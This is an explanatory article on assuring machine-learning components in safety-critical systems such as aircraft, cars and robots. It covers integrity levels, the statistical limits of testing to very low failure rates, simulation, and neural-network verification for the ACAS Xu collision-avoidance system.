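# Machine learning in cyber-physical systems and robots: where safety requirements call for slower, careful deployment

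## What a safety-critical system must show before it is used

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and control physical equipment, such as a car, an aircraft, a robot or a power plant. Many of these systems now contain components that engineers built by fitting a machine learning model to data instead of writing explicit rules, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. In most fields with such systems, regulators or technical standards require evidence of safety before a system enters service. The main standards took shape before deep learning became widespread, and were designed for software that people write to a specification.

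In these standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so engineers can compare a rare reactor meltdown with frequent car crashes. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a committee study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. It adapts its definitions from an international guide and treats safety as a matter of degree, counting a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. It differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted a level of risk that no airline could. For anyone adding a learned component to an airliner, the baseline is the record of commercial jets, which had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person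 who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

### How severity sets an integrity level

A rudder requires stronger proof of safety than a reading lamp because its failure could do more harm. Engineers assess what would happen if a function failed, and the severity of the consequences determines its integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous development and testing must be.

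The best-known scale of failure severity comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aeroplanes, sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class of failure. A minor failure, which slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur about once in a thousand hours (10⁻³). The limit is about 10⁻⁵ for a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins and may cause injuries. It falls to 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, which can kill or badly injure a few people, and to 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. At one failure in a billion flight hours, the FAA expects that no aircraft of the type will ever suffer it in service.

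The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. British regulators wanted all catastrophic failure conditions together to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred such conditions and allotted 10⁻⁹ to each. The FAA has kept the number because the aircraft that met it have a good safety record, but it warns against relying on the number alone. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

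Such probabilities suit parts that wear out at a known rate, but software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex functions may be impossible, and it points developers to a disciplined process of writing, checking and testing requirements. The more severe the effects of a failure, the more rigorous the process must be. Aviation engineers call this level of rigour the development assurance level (DAL). Confidence in a flight-control program therefore depends largely on how people built it, and only indirectly on a measured failure rate.

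Factories and process plants use a second scale, from the standard IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) describes how each safety function is given a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much it reduces risk, from a factor of 10 to 100 at SIL 1 to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. If a plant without protection would kill one person about every ten years, a SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 would lengthen the interval to about 800 years without making the accident less severe. For functions that work continuously, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* defines the levels by dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ at SIL 4. Aviation's figure for catastrophic failures is therefore at the strictest end of SIL 4. The National Academies give traffic lights at a junction as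 a plausible example of a SIL 1 system and electronic flight controls as one of SIL 4.

For cars, the standard ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that engineers assign a level to a hazard, and that the safety goal addressing the hazard inherits this level, as does every requirement derived from the goal. The level below ASIL A is "quality management", where ordinary good practice is enough. The level determines which techniques the standard recommends. At ASIL C and D, for example, it highly recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

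### Tracing each requirement to code and tests

All three ladders lead to a similar process, which engineers draw as a V. They work down the left side, where they analyse hazards, write safety requirements, refine these into software requirements and a design, and write the code. They then work up the right side, testing the code against the design, the design against the requirements, and the finished system against its purpose.

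The IEC gives the example of a valve that should open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to stop a pressure vessel from rupturing. A programmer can write this requirement as a comparison and a command, a reviewer can point to the line of code that contains it, and a tester can raise the pressure and time the valve. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that under aviation rules, every requirement must lead to code and every line of code must trace back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements exposes behaviour that nobody asked for.

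Requirements matter because a system built perfectly to a wrong specification can still hurt someone. In the 1970s designers worried mainly about random hardware failures, but the IEC created integrity levels largely because of systematic failures, such as wrong specifications and software errors. In a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, the primary cause was the specification in 44 percent of cases and design and implementation in 15 percent.

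A pedestrian detector in a car must identify pedestrians. This top-level requirement is clear, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of running someone over. At the next level down, they have to define "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair. It then replaces "pedestrian" with "person" to get closer to the intent, but "person" includes the driver of an oncoming lorry. Even with a perfect definition in words, the programmer would have only an array of pixel values to work with, and nothing in the array corresponds to a term such as "foot".

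To train a network to detect people, developers collect images and label the people in them. The National Academies say that this set of examples becomes the specification. According to the white paper, the data must therefore meet the requirements for any specification, including completeness. The data cannot be complete, because nobody can gather every possible camera image together with every possible reading from the other sensors. The National Academies point out that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs. Neural networks do not reliably behave that way.

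*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that developers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that fulfil it. They can show that the network detected a particular child behind a parked car, but not that it detects children behind parked cars in general. They also cannot trace the model back to its requirements, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. One network trained to tell bears from dogs turned out to use snow in the background as evidence for a bear. In hand-written code, a reviewer would have noticed a line that tested for snow. When such a network errs, nothing in it has broken; engineers call this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency. Retraining on a slightly different dataset can also change the network's internal structure arbitrarily, so earlier review work may not carry over.

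Some of this difficulty comes from the task rather than from machine learning. Salay and colleagues argue that recognising a pedestrian may be inherently unspecifiable, because people understand such categories partly through examples, and rules capture them only in part. A hand-written detector would have the same gap in its specification and would probably detect pedestrians less accurately. Salay and colleagues propose requiring ordinary programming wherever engineers can specify a function fully, and accepting partial specifications elsewhere. For example, a specification could state that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so the system can discard taller candidates. Such a rule removes false alarms, but it does not prevent the dangerous error of missing a person.

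For high integrity levels, Salay and colleagues do not expect more data to lower the error rate enough. They call for fault tolerance, using either several recognisers with different models and training sets or an envelope of known safe behaviours from which the learned component may choose. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) reach much the same position in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*. They write that designers typically have to move responsibility for safety away from the learned channel, often to a simpler one that is easier to check, because the requirements are incomplete and there is no adequate way to analyse the trained model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* offers the more modest option of narrowing the requirement to cases that the detector can handle, which increases assurance but reduces usefulness.

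### Which fields demand high assurance

The upper rows of the table cover seven of the twelve classes of safety-critical system that the National Academies list. The last two rows cover common uses of machine learning for which nobody asks for comparable proof.

| Field | Typical functions | Who is exposed to harm | Time for a person to step in | Safe stopped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Flight control, engine control, collision avoidance | Passengers, crew, people on the ground | Seconds near the ground, longer at altitude | None until the aircraft has landed |
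| Rail | Train control, braking, automatic train protection | Passengers, track workers, people at crossings | Seconds, with long braking distances | Usually: the train stands still |
| Nuclear power | Reactor control, emergency shutdown, cooling | Staff and the surrounding population | Seconds to hours | Partial: the reactor still needs cooling after shutdown |
| Medicine | Ventilators, defibrillators, radiotherapy machines | Mainly the patient | Seconds to minutes | For a radiotherapy beam, yes; for a ventilator, no |
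| Road vehicles | Braking, stability control, collision avoidance | Occupants, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | Often a second or two | Partial: safe at the kerb, dangerous in a fast lane |
| Machinery | Robot control, safety lockouts | Workers nearby | Less than a second at close range | Usually: the machine stops |
| Power grids | Grid control | Everyone who depends on the supply | Seconds to minutes | None: a blackout is itself harmful |
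| Spam filtering, customer segmentation | Sorting messages or buyers | Nobody, physically | Hours or days | Yes: staff do the sorting |
| Everyday translation, speech recognition | Producing text | Seldom anyone, physically | As long as the reader likes | Yes: the user does without |

How much evidence of safety a system needs before it is used depends mostly on how severe the harm from a failure could be. The risk to bystanders also matters, because a pedestrian never agreed to take part in the trial of a driverless car and can't avoid the risk by choosing not to buy one. A human can serve as the safeguard only if there is enough time to step in. A reader who doubts a translation can reread it, but a driver whose car misjudges a junction has a second or two to react and may be looking elsewhere.

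Fields with similar injuries can treat a doubtful component very differently because only some of their systems have a safe stopped state. If stopping is harmless, a designer can have the machine halt at any suspected fault and lose only production. An aircraft in flight and a ventilator in use cannot safely stop. The upper and lower rows differ most in whether an error can be reversed. For example, a user can recover a lost message from the spam folder.

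The strictness of a safety requirement depends on what the system does rather than which industry uses it. The FAA sets no probability requirement for failures that do not affect safety, and it gives passenger entertainment as an example of equipment whose failure should have no such effect. A machine-learning program that recommends films can therefore be installed on an airliner with little trouble, provided it cannot disturb anything else on board. A translation program, by contrast, becomes safety-critical when a hospital starts to rely on it for instructions about doses.

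### The National Academies study and its 97 percent

The National Academies released their study on 22 October 2025. It describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and covers only physical systems, not chatbots or other purely digital products, though the committee acknowledged that these can also do harm. The central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other. Researchers optimise the accuracy of single components on benchmarks, while safety engineers want to know how a whole system fails.

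Good benchmark results carry over poorly to real use, partly because training usually minimises the average error. This favours common cases over rare ones, and many dangerous situations are rare. Systems on public roads also work in what the committee calls an open world, where unfamiliar vehicles and objects will turn up. The National Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector, but such detectors work only if the training data already varied in the ways that new things will differ, and nobody can check that before deployment. Formal proof cannot yet solve these problems. The committee found verification tools for neural networks to be "orders of magnitude behind" the perception models in use, since researchers had benchmarked the tools on small image collections. Two years of progress may have changed the particular scores, but the argument about rare cases and missing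 specifications does not depend on them.

The National Academies write that a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹. They compare this with the best image classifier, which labels 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, and so has an error rate of 3 percent. They conclude that machine learning alone cannot close this gap.

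The two numbers have different units. The 97 percent accuracy, from a 2019 paper, means three errors per hundred images. The summary gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, but on the aviation and industrial safety scales that figure means failures per hour of operation. To relate them, an engineer needs two quantities that ImageNet does not provide: the number *r* of situations per hour in which a perception error could cause harm, and the probability *p* that the complete system fails in such a situation. The rate of harmful failures is *r* × *p*. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore requires *p* to be at most 10⁻⁹ if a critical situation arises once an hour, or at most 10⁻⁶ if it arises once in a thousand hours.

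A classifier's error rate per frame can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a classifier with a 3 percent error rate would get about 1,080 of them wrong. Most of those errors would be harmless, like a confusion between two breeds of dog, and the next frame might correct them. But errors in successive frames are not independent. A network that fails to detect someone in dark clothes at dusk will tend to miss the same person a tenth of a second later. The chance of missing the same person in six frames running is therefore higher than the 0.03⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, that independence would imply. Radar and laser scanners, which the committee recommends, likewise help only to the extent that they do not fail along with the camera. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as heavy snow,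 disables several supposedly independent parts together.

The committee's conclusion still holds after the correction, because even the lenient *p* of 10⁻⁶ is 30,000 times smaller than 3 percent. As the committee says, the task is to build systems that reach the required failure rate even though their learned components do not.

### Demonstrated and guaranteed performance

Evidence that a system is safe can come from demonstrated performance, which is what the system has been observed to achieve in tests and operation. It can also come from guaranteed performance, which is what someone has proved, or what the design enforces, for every case within stated assumptions.

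*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, expresses the safety guarantee as a contract. Let *M* be the model, *A* the assumptions about its surroundings and *G* the condition its output must meet, such as locating an object to within 20 centimetres. The strict contract requires that, for every input *i*, if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds. No realistic perception network fulfils that, so the paper requires only that, when the assumptions hold, the output meets the condition with a probability high enough to satisfy an agreed acceptance criterion.

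Much of *A* consists of the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. A driving system might be approved for motorways, by day, in good weather. Developers can say more about a narrower domain, but the car also has to detect when it has left that domain. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but fog is harder to detect. If a learned component has to recognise fog, its errors become errors about where the guarantee applies.

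The weaker contract also depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly. Developers estimate a failure rate from a sample, and the Fraunhofer paper calls the unknown difference between that estimate and the rate in operation the assurance gap. This gap can be large. Suppose that a detector fails on 1 in 100 images with snow and on 1 in 10,000 without. A test set with 1 percent snow yields about 2 failures per 10,000 images. In a winter month with 20 percent snow, the same detector fails about 21 times per 10,000. The test was accurate for its own mix of images, and only the share of snow changed. A larger test with the same mix would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. For very rare failures, the size of the test needed also becomes an obstacle.

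Neither proof nor testing is enough to show that such components are safe, so developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for evidence and logical reasoning behind each safety claim. The argument is short for the pressure valve, but for the pedestrian detector it has to include reasons to expect that results on the test images will hold on the streets where the car will drive. Assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is safe enough for that use, can be no stronger than those reasons.

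## How much testing would demonstrate a rare failure rate

The most direct evidence of a low failure rate is a long run without a failure. If a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, independently from hour to hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). Statisticians commonly reject a value of *r* if it would produce a failure-free run that long less than 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *t* failure-free hours support the claim that *r* is below about 3/*t*, with 95 percent confidence. This confidence level means that a system with a worse rate would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the tested system has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

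Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software fails at random times because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. If each input has the same small probability *p* of reaching a fault, and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). This is almost exactly e^(−*Kpt*), so the program behaves as if it had a constant failure rate of *Kp* per hour.

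### Three billion hours

For aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the bound requires 3 billion failure-free hours. One unit running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand units would need 342 years. Even airliners in service do not accumulate enough hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives figures of perhaps a thousand test flights before certification and 62 million flights for the whole Airbus A320 family. If a particular failure had never happened in the A320 family's flights, that record would support a rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight.

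The target is not excessive, though. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Frequent bugs show up before rare ones, so each further gain takes more testing than the last.

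Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on programs failing independently, which testing cannot confirm. If three programs each err once in a million executions and their errors are independent, two of them will err together only about three times in a trillion. If two versions each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence implies a joint failure rate of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Yet if the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The same problem limits what a car maker can claim from running several pedestrian recognisers side by side, as Salay and colleagues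 propose.

Faster testing does help for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target would take 1.3 years. Emergency shutdown systems are of this kind, and their targets are often less strict. British nuclear guidance at the time never credited safety software with a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand, which about 30,000 failure-free demands would support. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

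*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for safety validation at SIL 4, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation relies on a disciplined development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that if a risk analysis requires 10⁻⁹, that figure has to cover design faults too, and following good practice does not demonstrate that the software meets it. They would rather design the surrounding system so that it does not depend on software this reliable.

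### Hundreds of millions of miles

Roads have a less demanding benchmark. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 US rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance needed without a death, about 275 million miles. The table shows the report's results for this and two harder questions, all at 95 percent confidence. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

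| What the test should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
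| The rate is 20 percent better than the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row assumes that no one dies during the test. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Small improvements are even harder to prove, and showing a 5 percent reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

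In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and it matters for companies that already run large fleets. But Kalra and Paddock asked what test driving could show before the cars go on sale, and putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to a release. At human drivers' fatality rate, about 96 people would die over those 8.8 billion miles.

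*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the approximation. Their larger figures involve dozens of expected deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

### What prior evidence can save

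A manufacturer knows more about a car than its test mileage. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to show that a test of feasible length adds little to what was already known. An observer who starts with no information and sees *t* failure-free hours should give even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours without failing. To expect a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer must have expected about a million before it.

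The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers can justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design goal. From all the priors that fit the statement, the assessor then takes the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let *ε* be the goal, *θ* the prior confidence that the car meets it, *p* the higher rate that the test should rule out, and *n* the number of miles without a death. The worst case puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε* and the rest on a rate just above *p*. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is then

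*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the mileage needed to test a car designed to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs 69 million miles without a death if its prior confidence that the car meets the design goal is 90 percent, and 476 million if it is 10 percent. By the same formula, RAND's 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of about one half, although "confidence" has a different meaning in RAND's calculation. Under this method, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal.

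The reduction in required miles disappears if people die during testing. After 43 deaths, a company with the 90 percent prior would need 79 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

Ninety percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a strong claim to make before any road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it mainly on a separate, conventionally verified safety subsystem that can stop the car. The confidence should reflect how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. This evidence also accumulates slowly. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92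 percent, provided the new project resembles the old ones. A learned driving system has few close predecessors with long records, so most of the prior confidence has to come from the parts around it.

### When the car or the road changes

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, the test conditions match those of later use, and the software does not change. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones quotes, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

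Test miles can be unrepresentative in ways that the total does not show. Developers nearly always test with a trained operator ready to take over, so a clean record reflects both the car and the operator. RAND's benchmark covers all roads and weather, so a car that drives only in some conditions needs a benchmark for those conditions. The rate for human drivers also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

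The records may lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car's planned manoeuvre can go ahead. A log may show that the monitor erred four times, but not whether each error was needless braking or a missed danger. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The monitor's successive decisions are also linked, so treating each as an independent trial is at best an approximation.

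Software updates cause a more basic difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired software except by running it for a long time. On the strictest reading, a company that updates its cars every few weeks would have to start its testing over with each update.

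Earlier miles can still count if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is of this. Suppose that the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. At 99 percent confidence, it needs another 19 million. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the new one meets the design goal. Past a certain point, a longer record without a death for the old version increases the requirement, because it is evidence that the old version was exceptionally good, and the new one may not match it.

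Engineers may be able to justify 99 percent for a small change to a well-separated part. They have less evidence for that figure when a network has been retrained, because its internal structure may have changed arbitrarily. Their case is stronger if an unchanged safety subsystem catches most of the network's errors, because the overall failure rate then depends less on the network.

The same question arises when the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car whose software stays the same as winter changes to summer. In its numerical example, difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With these figures, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about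 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves to future work the case where both the surroundings and the software change.

### Simulation and near misses

Simulators can accumulate test miles much faster than road driving can. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. If 10 billion simulated miles passed without a fatal crash, the 3/*t* rule would put the fatal crash rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per simulated mile. That bound would apply to real roads only if the simulator produced dangerous situations as often as they occur there and the simulated car responded to them as the real one would.

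In most simulation, testers choose difficult scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, because these expose faults sooner than ordinary driving does. To turn the results into a failure rate, they must weight each scenario by its frequency on the road. If a car hits the pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 simulated trials, and such a situation arises once in a million miles, the collision rate is 10⁻⁸ per mile. If the situation arises ten times as often, the collision rate is ten times as high.

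Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice lacks this link. Developers may cover every category on their list and still not know the remaining risk or when to stop testing. Finding more bugs doesn't guarantee a safer car either. A study of large IBM systems found many faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, and fixing those improves safety less than fixing a few that cause frequent failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes. It also describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more frequent steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100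 given the one before. Its rate can then be estimated with thousands of runs instead of millions, but this is still the rate in the simulator.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the difference between simulated and real behaviour. The bound holds across all of a system's states with a stated probability. It can show that a simulated car brakes much like the real one, but estimating how often pedestrians step into the road requires data from real roads.

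Near misses and minor crashes are more common than deaths. Human drivers in the RAND data had about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a crash rate takes far fewer miles to measure than a death rate. To infer the death rate from the crash rate, an assessor needs to know the ratio for the automated car, which may be quite different. A car that brakes abruptly might have many harmless rear-end collisions and few deaths, while one that drives smoothly but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian might have the reverse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) reject safety claims based on extrapolating the falling number of human takeovers.

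For near misses, analysts also have to judge what would have happened otherwise. If a safety driver or monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to replay the event in simulation without the intervention, and sometimes model how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

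## Aircraft collision avoidance by neural network: simulation against proof

Test drives and simulations only sample the situations a system may meet. For some small learned components, researchers can try to cover every situation with a proof. The most closely studied example is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises the drone once a second. It can advise a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, to either side, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

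### A table of scores and 45 networks

The original ACAS Xu design contains no machine learning. Its engineers describe an encounter by seven variables: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Dividing each variable into steps gives a grid of 120 million points. At each point *s*, a table holds a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each of the five advisories *a*. Engineers compute the scores by dynamic programming, which repeats the update

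*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

until the scores settle. Here *R* penalises near collisions and also needless alerts, *T* is the probability that the encounter moves to *s*′ in the next step, the maximum is over the next advisory *a*′, and *γ* is a factor that discounts later results. In flight, the system looks up its situation and picks the advisory with the highest score.

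The full table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it needed over 2 GB, too much for the certified computers in aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the size of the thinned table, but was 50 times slower to use. They then split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a network of about 11,000 parameters on each. Because only one of these networks runs at a time, the system was slightly faster than the table.

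When advisories have close scores, a small error can change which one ranks highest. A network trained in the ordinary way, by minimising squared error, reproduced the table's turn advisories in only 72 to 74 percent of cases. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90 and 94 percent by penalising errors that could change the ranking more heavily.

The table and the networks were compared in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The main measure was the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It was 1.472 per 10,000 encounters for the table and 1.846 for the first set of 45 networks, about a quarter higher. After two corrections to the training, the networks' figure fell to 1.451. The final networks also gave slightly fewer alerts than the table, but they reversed the direction of a turn more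 often, in 3.1 percent of encounters compared with 2.7 percent for the table.

The final difference is about 21 near collisions in 10 million encounters, which is too few to show that the networks are safer. The results are good evidence that the networks do about as well as the table on average, but only for the one mix of encounters tested. The rates also can't be compared directly with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, because they are per encounter and the limit is per flight hour.

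### Proving one property of one network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for proving statements about neural networks, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each property combines a condition on the input with a requirement on the output. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) examines one of the hardest to check. The intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, between 8 and 23 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and flying in almost the opposite direction to the drone. Both aircraft are slow, and the previous advisory was a weak right turn. Under these conditions, the network must advise a strong left turn. Infinitely many inputs meet the condition, so testing cannot cover them all.

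A network with one input and two units is enough to show how a proof works. The input *x* is the intruder's distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. Each unit computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero, as the units in the ACAS Xu networks do. The first outputs *h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 1) and the second *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*). The score for turning exceeds the score for flying on by *m* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂. The property to prove is that *m* is above zero for every *x* in the range.

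Reluplex searches for an input *x* that violates the property. Each unit in the network is either on, and passes its sum through, or off, and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a standard algorithm can check.

- With the first unit on and the second off, *x* is at least 1 and *m* = 2.5 − *x*, which is never below 0.5.
- With the first off and the second on, *x* is at most 1 and *m* = 0.5 + *x*, which is never below 0.5 either.
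- Both units can be on together, or off together, only at *x* = 1, where *m* is 1.5.

No combination allows a violation, so the property holds for every *x*, including values nobody tried. Two units have only four combinations, but a published ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex can skip most of them, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

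Later tools mostly use bound propagation, which passes whole ranges through the network. If *x* lies between 0 and 2, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *m* is at least −0.5. This bound is too loose to settle the question because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which no value of *x* can make happen. The tool therefore splits the range. For *x* from 0 to 1, the first unit gives zero, so *m* is at least 0.5. For *x* from 1 to 2, the second unit gives zero and the same bound holds, which completes the proof.

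Real networks may need a great many splits. Jia and Rinard timed ReluVal, a tool of this kind, on the strong-left property. It took 0.6 seconds for a network with 250 units and 171 seconds for one with 700.

### Single outputs and the closed loop

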